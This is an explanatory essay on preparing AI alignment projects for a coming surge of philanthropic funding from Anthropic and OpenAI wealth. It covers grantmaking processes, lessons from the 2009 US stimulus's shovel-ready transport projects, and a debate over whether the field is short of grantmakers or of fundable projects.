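# Preparing alignment projects for funding before a surge of money arrives

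## Where the new money comes from and how a grant is made

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers test whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, look inside models for the computations behind an answer, and design safeguards for systems more capable than today's. Many work at AI companies. Others work at universities, at nonprofits or on their own, and much of their work depends on grants from philanthropists. In late 2025, people in the field began to discuss a coming funding surge, in which the available money would grow faster than funders could add staff or find projects. Most of the money would come from the wealth that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have created for their founders, their employees and the foundation that controls OpenAI.

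A project's cost depends largely on how many people it employs. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a few million dollars can pay dozens of people for several years. Three million dollars spread over 24 people for two years is $62,500 per person per year, which is closer to a fellowship stipend than to an engineer's salary. Experienced staff cost more. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads (an assumed figure), a new organisation of five needs $1 million a year. An established group can use far larger sums. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes an award of $36.6 million in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. Compute, the rented processor time used to train and run models, is an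 additional cost. Someone who only queries a public model spends little on it, while a team that trains its own models can spend more on compute than on staff.

### Who pays now

Redwood's grant came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its growth accounts for much of the growth in AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research, policy work and the training of newcomers. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, counted about $9 million in donations to AI safety from all donors in 2017. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic spending on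 AI safety up to mid-2026 was less than $5 billion.

The $1 billion planned for AI safety in 2026 is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's expected total. TNW reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected the organisation to give away $2 billion across all its causes that year, with roughly half going to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, and the plan would require nearly all of it. Perhaps one figure counts promises and the other payments. Either way, the $1 billion is still only planned, unlike the $400 million already given.

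No other grantmaker in AI safety is close to that size. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project advise wealthy donors and offer funds those donors can give through, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but that covers all its work, such as using AI to fight disease.

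### What the Anthropic listing changed

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. The offering and a private sale alongside it raised nearly $120 billion, but only about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold stock and might donate the proceeds, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The company keeps almost all the rest and intends to spend it on computing and other business costs. The listing matters to donors because it gave their shares a market price and set dates on which they may sell or give them away.

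The biggest promise comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued those pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not binding. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, a phrase highlighted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The co-founders have yet to settle amounts, timing or recipients.

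Under a separate scheme, the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, giving three for each share from longer-serving staff and one for each share from newer staff. About half the workforce takes part. Canelakes reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that put the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, which implies an average match of about 2.3 to one. The matching shares carry no votes, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides that such shares generally become ordinary shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them for cash.

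Anthropic itself committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in October 2026, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. This is the pool least likely to pay for alignment research outside the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) places safety and interpretability research inside the company, and lists large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI as possible uses of the fund.

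OpenAI's contribution depends on its foundation's 26% stake in the company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $130 billion. Five months earlier, Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, had valued it at about $220 billion. The estimates differ because Olson's figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, while Ransohoff's is based on a valuation of $850 billion.

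| Pool | Approximate value | When money can move | Commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Part after about 180 days, the rest within 365 | Revocable pledges | Pollard; Canelakes |
| Anthropic employees, with company match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 | Pledged shares plus a contractual match | Canelakes |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet | Shares already in the fund, which the company owns | Canelakes |
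| OpenAI Foundation | $130–220 billion | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Stake already belongs to the foundation | Olson; Ransohoff; TNW |

Every value in the table moves with a share price or a private valuation. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 on 23 November, a fall that reduced the Public Benefit Fund's value by about $8 billion. They then dropped below the offer price but had recovered to about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune's report *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price, roughly $120, the fund's stake is worth about $102 billion. That price is also close to $124.50, where the board could first add to the fund on TechCrunch's reading of the baseline.

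The dates are more certain than the values. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after a listing. For most Anthropic holders it lasts up to 180 days from 18 November 2026, until the middle of May 2027, but it can end sooner once the company reports its first-quarter results. For the co-founders it lasts up to a year, though part of their holding can be released around the 180-day mark. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which took the schedule from the prospectus, reports that some shares are available well before then. Staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further batches of 303 to 353 million, from all kinds of holder, follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion shortly after the company publishes its annual results.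 Funders should therefore expect the money to arrive in stages, with most employees' gifts becoming possible in spring 2027 and most of the founders' later that year.

Gifts around the time of the listing have been small compared with these sums, and none of the reported ones went to alignment research. Earlier in November, Anthropic pledged $50 million to the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and similar causes. According to Pollard, the US Treasury Secretary said the day after the listing that at least one co-founder would soon give to a federal savings programme for children.

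### How much might be spent each year

A stock of wealth is not a budget, and the most widely quoted attempt to turn one into the other is Ransohoff's. Nan Ransohoff, who runs work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published her essay in May 2026, before the listing and before the Public Benefit Fund existed. She multiplied the assets available for philanthropy by the share of them that donors would want to spend each year. The assets came in three parts:

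- the OpenAI Foundation: $850 billion × 26% ≈ $220 billion;
- Anthropic's co-founders: $900 billion × 13% (their combined stake) × 80% (the pledge) ≈ $90 billion;
- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion in charitable accounts.

She adjusted the last figure from an outside estimate that put employees' accounts at $20–40 billion when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling that estimate proportionally to a $900 billion valuation would give $51–103 billion, so her $60 billion is near the bottom of that range. The total is $370 billion. At a 10% payout rate, donors would aim to spend $37 billion a year. For the upper end, she supposed that both companies double in value and that donors who worry about AI raise their rate to 15%. That gives $111 billion a year, which she rounded to about $100 billion.

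Ransohoff's range covers every cause these donors might choose, from malaria to animal welfare to scientific research, and she compared it with about $600 billion in annual American giving. She called it napkin arithmetic and said it could be wrong if either company did badly, listings were delayed, or donors were more cautious than she assumed.

Berger thinks the order of magnitude is right. In a debate published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he put the assets at perhaps $400 billion and called a 10% payout rate "not a crazy assumption", but warned that the real range of outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests. His opponent, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, disputed the rate, saying that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave a fairly steady 1% or 1.5% a year. Nick Allardice, who heads the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly,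 uses a base rate of 1.2% of assets. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes that figure with approval. It also cites the journalist Michael Kavate, who could name only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent a tenth of their fortunes a year. At 1.2%, assets of $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year instead of $37 billion.

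That comparison is somewhat unfair to Ransohoff, because the two rates have different denominators. The 1.2% is the share of their total wealth that very rich people give away. Most of her $370 billion is already in a foundation or in accounts set aside for charity, where higher rates are normal. She cites 5–9% a year for foundations and 20–25% for donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The donor cannot take the money back, but no law sets a deadline for giving it to a working charity.

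Reich regards these accounts as a scandal, since the firms that hold them earn fees on the balance and so have a reason to keep it invested. Berger replied that the accounts pay out around 20% a year on average, well above the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich accepted roughly that average but said that some donors empty their accounts within a few years while others leave them untouched for life, and that the industry doesn't publish figures for individual accounts. Anthropic's staff may well give more slowly than average, since they are mostly young and have demanding jobs. Adam Nash expects them to give faster than earlier generations, but he runs Daffy, which provides such accounts to Anthropic employees.

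Applying a separate rate to each pool gives a middle figure of about $24 billion a year. That includes $11 billion from the OpenAI Foundation (5% of $220 billion), $12 billion from employees (20% of $60 billion) and $1.4 billion from the founders (1.2% of their total wealth, which is $117 billion on Ransohoff's inputs). This may be too high for the early years. The 5% minimum applies to private foundations, and Berger suspects the OpenAI Foundation will become one, but it was not one when he spoke. Its planned $1 billion for 2026 is less than 0.5% of its stake, and if the amount stayed at that level, the total would be closer to $14 billion a year.

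Past giving by the very rich partly supports the slower estimates. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little in their first years of wealth because they are busy, although he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. But someone who believes that AI will transform the world within ten years has little reason to save charitable money for the twenty after that. Earlier donors lacked this motive, and Reich cited it in arguing for a higher estimate. The field has also lost promised money recently, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

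Nobody knows what share of this money will go to AI safety, let alone to alignment research. If AI safety receives 5%, the sceptics' $4.4 billion would yield about $220 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. Ransohoff's $37 billion would yield $1.85 billion, and her upper figure would yield $5 billion. The low case would be a large increase for a field of this size, but existing funders might handle it with some hiring. In the high case, the field would receive as much every year as its entire philanthropic spending to date. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the judgement of his organisation, Coefficient.

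### From first contact to payment

However much money arrives, grantmakers have to find, investigate and recommend individual grants, and major funders say they have too few grantmakers. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and wanted to start their own organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks a slower grant process would probably have lost them.

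Either the researchers or the grantmaker can make first contact. The researchers might answer a request for proposals, a funder's public call describing the work it wants to pay for. A single call can bring in 500 projects. They might also meet the grantmaker at a conference. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, outlines a project to fill it and recruits someone to run it. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, did a version of this when he noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, run one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

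The proposal has now entered the pipeline, the set of projects at stages from idea to payment. Most proposals leave it early. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would let him reject a proposal soonest, which gives him more time for stronger proposals and weak applicants a quicker answer.

If no quick objection turns up, the grantmaker vets the project's merit, people, budget, legal standing and possible harms. When judging merit, grantmakers in AI safety calculate less than those in global health. They rely on rules of thumb, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants, and use rough arithmetic only for narrower matters such as the likely attendance at a conference. Applicants have a reason to present themselves well, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and to neutral experts who can assess the work. Suppose a founder's previous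 project broke up because he screamed at his staff, but he has since had anger management training and seems to get on with his present team. The grantmaker has to decide how much that history should count, and how closely to supervise him if the grant goes ahead. It also matters whether other funders have turned the project down, because they may have had good reasons.

The grantmaker then compares the project with the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar that the funder will fund. In global health, Coefficient's bar is that each dollar should help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It has no such number for AI safety, where the bar is a matter of judgement and two careful grantmakers can place it differently.

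The funder then sets the terms. It may give unrestricted money, pay for only part of the plan, or offer to support the same team on another project. It may also promise more money once the researchers reach a milestone. A tranche is a part of a grant that the funder pays when a date or condition is met. The grantmaker writes up the case for the grant, including the main doubts, for whoever makes the final decision. At a large funder this is usually a senior colleague, but at an advisory organisation it may be the donor, who tends to know less about the field and care more about whether the project excites them.

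After approval, the two sides sign an agreement and the funder sends the money. A new team without charitable status often needs an existing charity to receive and administer the grant. A donor who gives from a donor-advised fund recommends the payment, and the charity that holds the account makes its own check before releasing the money.

The time this takes varies too much for a standard figure, and 80,000 Hours gives none. Its interviewees suggest that an answer one week sooner may decide whether an applicant takes the grant or a full-time job. After paying, the grantmaker checks in, sometimes every other week and sometimes once a year, and advises on hiring or board members if the founders want it. When the money runs low, the grantmaker decides whether to renew the grant. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours about grantees who were shocked to lose their funding, even though the grantmakers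 thought they had given clear warnings.

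## What the 2009 US stimulus showed about ready-to-start projects

In February 2009, more than a year into a deep recession, the US Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a package of tax cuts and spending that eventually cost about $831 billion. The Department of Transportation received $48.1 billion of this, mostly for grants to states and cities for roads, public transit, railways and airports. State highway departments and local transit agencies had to find uses for the money in months instead of years, largely with the staff they already had. Grantmakers in a funding surge would be in a similar position. The Act also paid for medical research, but politicians' promises of ready-to-start projects were about construction. The fullest account of the results is the National Academies' *Transportation Investments in Response to Economic Downturns*, by a committee of the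 Transportation Research Board, which advises US governments on transport.

### Where "shovel-ready" came from

A shovel-ready project is one planned far enough that work can start soon after money arrives. The linguist Ben Zimmer (2009), in *shovel-ready (1995)*, traced the phrase to a newspaper in Worcester, Massachusetts, which used it in February 1995 about plans for new schools. Officials were hurrying to meet a 1 June deadline for the state to consider their plans for 90% reimbursement. The newspaper's definition, which Word Spy's *shovel-ready* quotes, required finished drawings, environmental permits, local approvals and "money in hand". An electricity company, National Grid, registered a website under the name in 1998, according to World Wide Words' *Shovel-ready*, but few people outside the building trade knew the phrase until Barack Obama won the presidency in November 2008. That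 December he said on television that every governor he had met had shovel-ready projects.

The economist Amanda Page-Hoongrajok, who interviewed dozens of state and local officials about their building plans, thinks the idea of using stimulus money for ready-to-start projects was flawed because projects that are ready usually have funding already. She told Governing for *The Economic Lessons Biden Learned from Obama and Roosevelt* that an agency with a finished design for a large bridge had most likely already found the money to build it. Only transit agencies told her that they had projects they could launch immediately. An official in Philadelphia said that other parts of local government needed at least a year to set up a project and another two or three years to spend the money.

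She slightly overstates the case, because a finished plan can lose its funding in a recession. California had a list of shovel-ready projects and used the stimulus to fund all of them. But the national supply was limited. The journalist Jonathan Alter, in a passage reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *The Lie of Shovel Ready Jobs*, put it at $20–40 billion of construction contracts. Even $40 billion is less than the Act gave to transport alone.

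### Money committed and money spent

Congress set deadlines because earlier programmes of this kind had been slow. After the recession of 1981–82, it passed a jobs act that included money for public works. By June 1984 unemployment had returned to its earlier level, but agencies had spent only a third of the act's funds. In 1986 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recommended that future programmes have deadlines for committing and spending money. According to the National Academies committee, the White House budget office replied that deadlines would lead to waste.

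The 2009 Act followed the auditors' advice on commitments. Each state had to commit half of its highway money within 120 days of receiving its allocation, by 30 June 2009, and all of it within a year. States normally have three or four years to commit federal highway money. The department would take back any uncommitted money and give it to states that had met the deadline. The first highway deadline did not apply to money that states had to pass on to local areas, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *N 4510.708* (2009). Transit agencies had 180 days to commit the first half of their money and a year to commit the rest.

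Under the Act, a state "obligates", or commits, money when it proposes a specific project and the department approves it, even if construction hasn't started. The federal government must then reimburse the state for the cost. According to Grabell's *How and How Not to Jumpstart a Recovery*, the original plan was to start construction within 90 days, but the final rules required only approval within 120. Construction often began six months to a year after that.

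States and transit agencies met essentially all of the deadlines, so in 2010 the department had no uncommitted highway money to redistribute. Spending took much longer. By the end of September 2009 the department had paid out $3.4 billion, or 7% of the total, compared with the roughly $5 billion congressional forecasters had expected. GAO's *Recovery Act* (2011) reports that by 31 May 2011, 27 months after the Act passed, agencies had committed 95% of the money available for projects and spent 63% of what they had committed. The amount spent was $28.2 billion, or 59% of the full $48.1 billion.

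Part of the gap comes from the accounting. The federal government pays a state only after the state has paid its contractors and filed a claim, and some California towns waited until a project was finished before claiming anything. Payment figures therefore lag behind construction. They still reflect the work done better than commitment figures do, and the Act's deadlines applied only to commitments.

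### What the deadlines selected

States put $13.2 billion, half of their stimulus highway money, into pavement improvement (resurfacing or rebuilding existing roads). In 2006–2008 such work made up 16% of the cost of new projects in the regular federal highway programme. (GAO's figure of 68% for the stimulus also includes road widening.) Transit agencies put 23% of their stimulus money into buses and only 4% into rail cars, compared with 16% and 12% of their capital spending in normal years. Buying rail cars is complicated and takes several years.

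Resurfacing suited the deadlines because the jobs are small and routine, rarely need a long environmental review, and are already on most highway departments' maintenance schedules. Officials told GAO that the deadline was the main factor in choosing projects and that it sometimes ruled out work that might have had a higher priority. California officials said they would probably have chosen more large projects with more time. *Obama Addresses the Controversy Over "Shovel-Ready"* (Halbur, 2009) quotes Obama describing the same tension in December 2009. He said that repaving a highway is quick but may repeat "the needs of the past", while projects with greater long-term benefits may need extensive planning.

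Officials in Virginia and Washington State, however, said they had met the deadlines while still paying for their own priorities. Much of the resurfacing had passed the agencies' normal tests before the Act, so the money mostly bought useful work sooner. The National Academies committee thought agencies would probably have found some projects of greater long-term value without the deadline, but it also said the deadline may have been a "reasonable compromise" with the need for speed.

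Nobody measured how much the deadlines reduced the value of the projects chosen. GAO recommended that the department assess the projects' long-term benefits, but the department did not commit to doing so, citing the limits of its data and the expense of the analysis. The evidence that better projects lost out therefore rests on statements by officials responsible for roads, who could be expected to prefer longer deadlines.

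### Which channels were fast

Speed depended heavily on the channel through which money reached a project. The figures below, from the National Academies, are shares of each programme's full budget.

| Programme | Budget | Channel | Spent by March 2011 | Spent by March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amtrak, the national rail operator | $1.3 billion | Grant to one existing body | 91% | 100% |
| Airports | $1.1 billion | Existing grant programme | 95% | 98% |
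| Highways | $27.5 billion | Mostly existing formulas | 68% | 88% |
| Transit | $8.4 billion | Existing formulas, plus top-ups | 62% | 86% |
| TIGER grants | $1.5 billion | New competition | 5% | 38% |
| Intercity passenger rail | $8.0 billion | New competition | 1% | 7% |

The formulas divide money among states and cities by measures such as population and miles of road. Each recipient knew roughly how much it would get, and its staff already knew the rules. Existing projects spent additional money even faster. The department reserved $750 million of the transit money for projects that were under way, already had federal grants and looked able to spend more soon. Eleven projects shared this money and had spent all of it by May 2011, when the main transit programme had spent 63% of its commitments.

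TIGER (Transportation Investment Generating Economic Recovery) was a new competition open to road, rail, transit and port projects. The department had to write selection criteria for both TIGER and the passenger rail grants, then invite and judge applications. It announced the winners about a year after the Act passed. The applicants were also new to the process. Many states had small rail programmes, and officials told the committee they found the rail rules confusing.

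The table cannot separate the effects of competition from those of inexperience and size, so it does not show that competition is slow in itself. Congress also gave both programmes later deadlines, September 2011 for TIGER and September 2012 for rail, and the rail programme included work that would have been slow under any rules, such as the first part of California's high-speed line. Michael Grabell, who spent three years reporting on the stimulus, considers TIGER a model for later programmes because it made local leaders plan as a region and combine several kinds of transport. But as with resurfacing, there are no measurements of the benefits to compare with the delay.

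Two examples from outside transport suggest that inexperience mattered a great deal. The government gave $1.6 billion to clean up the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, where contractors with well-established plans were already in place. They hired thousands of workers as soon as the money arrived in the summer of 2009, and local unemployment fell from 10.2% to 8.5% within months. Home insulation grants went much less smoothly. The federal government paid states, which paid local nonprofits, which hired contractors, and these organisations suddenly had 20 to 30 times their usual budget. During the first year, new federal wage rules also halted projects that were ready to start. When Grabell wrote in 2012, states still had roughly $1 billion unspent.

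### Costs outside the programme

The same engineers and administrators handled the stimulus grants and the regular federal highway programme, which had more lenient deadlines. By the end of June 2010, states had left $19.7 billion of their regular highway money uncommitted, compared with an average of $12.1 billion at that point in the three previous years. Federal payments to states under the regular programme were also $4.3 billion, or 18%, below average in the first ten months of 2010. Some state officials told GAO they did not have the staff to do both. The extra $7.6 billion left uncommitted equals more than a quarter of the stimulus money for highways, so judging the stimulus only by how quickly states committed its money makes it seem more effective than it was.

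States also assigned stimulus money to some work that they had planned to do anyway, which freed their own money for other uses. The department restricted this by letting a state move a project from its own budget to the stimulus only if it used the savings for other highway projects that met the same deadlines. But a state could achieve the same result by scheduling less resurfacing of its own in later years, and no rule could easily stop that. The finding that half the money went to pavement therefore does not show how much extra pavement states laid.

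Congress had foreseen the problem and required each governor to certify that the state would keep up its planned transport spending. The requirement proved hard to enforce, and the department issued guidance on it seven times in the first year. By the department's preliminary count, 29 states met the requirement and 21 did not, in some cases because their fuel taxes and other transport revenues had fallen in the recession. GAO had already estimated in 2004 that states used about half of the increases in federal highway aid since 1982 to replace state and local money.

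The last problem, uncertainty about regular highway funding, began before the stimulus projects did. The multi-year law that funded the highway programme expired in 2009, and Congress kept the programme going with short extensions until 2012. States cannot afford to design projects that they will probably never build, so the uncertainty slowed design work. In the committee's judgement, this probably left states with fewer valuable projects ready for construction when the stimulus money was available.

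### What officials and reviewers concluded

Obama came to regret the promise, telling the New York Times in October 2010 that "there's no such thing as shovel-ready projects" (quoted in Halbur 2010: *Obama Concedes Problems With "Shovel-Ready" Requirement*). Jared Bernstein, a White House economic adviser, defended the programme in an exchange reproduced in *"Shovel Ready" Was a Non-Starter From the Get-Go*, a blog post critical of the stimulus. He said that about 100 days in, the president had given agencies ambitious targets for speeding up. According to Bernstein, the agencies had exceeded every target, and more than 75,000 infrastructure projects were now running.

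Obama and Bernstein can both be right, because Obama was complaining about how long it takes to spend construction money, while Bernstein was talking about targets and the number of projects under way. An agency can meet every target for approvals and starts and still take years to spend most of its money. Ed Rendell, then governor of Pennsylvania, thinks the only real mistake was expecting construction to begin the day after the money arrived.

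For any new stimulus, the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* advises sending most of the money through existing programmes again. It also advises the department to publish the rules beforehand, because uncertainty about them slowed spending in 2009. It suggests splitting the deadline, so that states would have to commit part of the money quickly but would have the usual three or four years for the rest, which they could use for harder projects. It also proposes a permanent competitive programme that would make awards in ordinary years and speed up in a recession. Staff and applicants would then know the process, and a list of already assessed projects would be ready.

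The committee's most relevant recommendation was that states keep a larger backlog of projects with finished designs and environmental reviews. It acknowledged that plans go out of date and that the money spent on them is tied up until building starts. In return, an agency learns more about its options and can use money well when it arrives unexpectedly or when another project falls through. One federal rule discouraged this by requiring states to repay federal money spent on a design if construction didn't start within ten years. State officials also wanted stimulus money to cover engineering design, so that projects too slow for this round could move forward for a later one.

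These proposals are informed but untested judgements, based largely on interviews with state officials. Massachusetts did make one improvement during the programme, cutting its 26-step bidding process from 120 days to 44 by bringing each contract's reviewers together in regular meetings.

### How far the comparison holds for research

During a recession, stimulus spending has some value whatever it buys, because a worker on a mediocre road project still earns wages and spends them. On this view, even relabelling did little harm if the state used the freed money to avoid a tax rise. A research funder, by contrast, gains nothing from spending in itself. A weak alignment project uses up money and occupies researchers who might have done something better. Money the funder holds back is still there next year, so the funder has no reason to set itself a spend-it-or-lose-it rule.

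Delay can do harm in both cases, though. Stimulus money that arrives after the recovery has missed its purpose, as much of the 1983 money did. A safety method that arrives after developers have released the systems it was meant for may be much less useful, and a team whose members have other job offers can break up while it waits. The harm varies by project. A fellowship about to miss its summer intake needs an answer within the month, while a long theoretical project may lose little by waiting. So a funder has good reason to copy the split deadline and set aside only part of its money for quick decisions.

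If a funder set one short deadline for everything, the likely equivalents of road resurfacing would be renewals, larger budgets for established groups and another round of an existing fellowship. These can be good grants, and judging by the transport figures, the money would probably move quickly. But because they are easy to approve, they could take the whole surge and leave new organisations and less familiar research problems waiting. A funder would not notice this if it counted only approved grants. It would also need to record when grantees hired people and began work, and which promising proposals it turned down only because they were slow.

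The analogy is weakest for the backlog. A road design can wait for years, and any qualified contractor can build from it. A research plan often depends on two or three particular people, and a new AI model can answer its question or make it irrelevant within months. Research plans will therefore go out of date much faster, and a funder should expect to rewrite or abandon more of them. Application rules, standard grant agreements and a list of willing reviewers last longer. The experience with TIGER and home insulation suggests that leaving these until the money arrives delays spending.

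The size of the increase matters too. The Act's highway and transit money equalled 77% of the regular federal aid for 2008, and the committee judged that the agencies' administrative capacity had not seriously limited the spending, although it did slow their regular work. The insulation programme received 20 to 30 times its usual money and went badly. Ransohoff estimates that AI safety might receive $1.85 billion a year, which is more than four times what Coefficient gave to the field in 2025. That is proportionally much more than the highway departments had to absorb, but much less than the insulation programme received.

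The response of other funders is harder to predict. If a new donor pays for a project that Coefficient would have funded anyway, Coefficient can spend that money on another project. The new donor has then in effect added that other project to the field, which is fine if it is nearly as good. The expectation of money can also do harm before any arrives. When President Nixon vetoed a public works bill in 1971, he argued that an earlier programme had led towns to postpone projects they could have paid for themselves, because they hoped for federal money. A later study of the 1977 stimulus found some support for his argument. A funder that announces a large future pool of money could similarly lead smaller donors to delay grants, and researchers to delay work they might otherwise have started with what they had.

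## What limits spending, and how many projects to prepare

A funder that expects more money than it can spend well needs to find out what limits its spending, because the remedies differ. If good proposals arrive faster than its staff can read them, it should hire grantmakers, bring in outside reviewers or spend less time on each proposal. If good proposals are scarce, more reviewers will help little unless they can also get new projects started. If sound organisations already lack money, the funder can give them more immediately. In May 2026, people in and around AI safety funding argued over which of these describes their field, mostly in the comments below a job advertisement.

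### Too few grantmakers or too few projects

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient, wrote the advertisement, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expected a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

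Muehlhauser was recruiting, so he had a reason to make the job sound important. In a notice for the same hiring round, which covered more than ten posts, Coefficient Giving said that its grantmakers, including biosecurity staff, each move over $10 million a year on average, and that many people move over $50 million in their first year. Neither figure measures what a new hire adds, since colleagues might have made some of the same grants anyway.

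Julian Hazell had made a similar case in March, just after leaving Coefficient for another funder. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), he estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He said he had low confidence in this estimate, which took him 20 minutes. More useful evidence comes from his time at Coefficient, where he regularly saw proposals that plausibly cleared the funding bar wait too long or get turned down, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

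The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced, and named five organisations that he thought could absorb another $10 million, including METR, which tests what AI models can do, and MATS, which trains new researchers. He has also helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which brings in people for a month or two to recommend where millions of dollars should go. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same, unless this approach doesn't work, in which case the fund is doing harm and should stop.

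Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient thinks well of may still be short of money. It may want other funders so that it depends less on Coefficient. It may be able to do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to clear Coefficient's bar. It may be able to spend more money well than it could at its last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months. Or it may still be in the queue. Extra staff would help with the queue and the rechecks, but not with the bar or the wish for other funders. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year, so the disagreement was largely about how much to give them.

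Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from an earlier estimate to get about 1,400 people working full time on AI safety. He divided this by Hazell's figure of roughly 50 grantmakers to get 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations, which seemed to him too few to explain a shortage. The real load should be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and don't need grants.

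A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant people are those who could work on AI safety if funded. Starting a new organisation also takes far more of a grantmaker's time than renewing a grant, and even renewals can involve advice on hiring and strategy. Abramovitch answered that almost anyone could count as a potential worker. He added that if there is more money than projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

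His ratio roughly matches what is known of Coefficient's workload. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in 2026, lists 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient in 2025 and about 70 AI safety staff, or roughly three grants per person. But the 70 probably include managers and support staff, and the public list omits some grants. Counting the good proposals waiting to be read would be a better test, but nobody in the discussion had that number.

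Aaron Scher, who joined the discussion in July, asked when a grantmaking organisation would ever say it had enough staff. He thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, hiring more staff makes sense only if active grantmaking works, and he had not seen evidence that it works reliably.

Some evidence supports his description. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Coefficient, once said that his team had too few grantmakers. He added that when the team looked for grants it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were excellent and shovel-ready. Muehlhauser (2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

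I think the evidence fits a mixed diagnosis better than any single one.

Established organisations can often take more money immediately, so spending on them is limited mainly by the size of grant a funder is willing to make. Where proposals are waiting unread, funders need staff to review them. Where nobody has applied, there are too few founders, and grantmakers can help only to the extent that they can recruit some.

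### Lower standards and faster growth

Several commenters asked why Coefficient didn't relax its standards for grants or staff. One of them, Buhl, suspected that its grantmakers spent too long forming detailed views of each grant. Hazell replied in late June that funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before, though he called this a subjective impression.

Coefficient's hiring standard drew more anger. A rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient reported over 1,500 applications, although Muehlhauser had extended the deadline because too few had come in. Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient often ends a round with too few people above its bar, and that managers have little time to supervise weaker hires. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on its technical team, had given a similar answer earlier in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*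 (Mendel, 2025). He expected the team to lower its hiring bar slightly, but feared "diffuse long-term negative effects" from lowering it a lot. He conceded that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

Mendel's post also contains the best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more good grants. His team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. The team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If a shortage of good projects had been the main limit, the extra $100 million would probably have gone to noticeably weaker ones.

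But the team was judging its own grants, in a recruiting post, before most of the 2025 projects could have produced results. We also can't tell how much of the growth came from extra staff rather than from a larger budget or more applicants. The team had only three grant investigators at the time of the post, or about $47 million per investigator.

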